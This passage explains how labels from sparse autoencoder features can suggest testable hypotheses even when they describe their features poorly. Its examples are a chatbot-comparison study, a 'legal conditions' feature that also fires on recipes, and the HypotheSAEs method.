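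Jiang and colleagues use a similar method to compare different chatbots' answers. They find the features whose frequency differs most between two sets of answers, write new labels for the top 200, and have a language model summarize them as hypotheses. A judge then checks every answer for each proposed property. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The process cost between an eighth and a half as much as using language models alone. The judge's figures are still subject to the errors that Lee and colleagues describe, but they don't depend on the original labels.

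### Why a hypothesis needs less from a label

A label can suggest a good hypothesis even if it describes its feature badly. Suppose a feature is labeled "legal conditions" but also fires on conditions in recipes. Someone studying contracts might see the label and ask whether contracts with more conditions lead to more disputes. They would count the conditions in each contract and compare the counts with court records. The feature's firing on recipes wouldn't affect the answer, and if the hypothesis was wrong, they would lose only the time spent testing it.

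The recipes do count against the claim that a model has a feature for legal conditions. For that claim to hold, the label has to describe the feature's weak activations as well as its strong ones, and the feature has to fire reliably on legal conditions in new wording. A claim that the model has 164 legal features also depends on the labels of all the other features in the dictionary and on how the SAE happened to divide the subject. Checking the contracts wouldn't settle either claim, even if it confirmed the hypothesis about disputes.

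Bad labels can still cause researchers to miss hypotheses. If the label had been "commas", nobody would have thought to count conditions, and no later test would have revealed the missed idea. HypotheSAEs reduces this risk by choosing features for how well they predict the outcome, before anyone reads a label.
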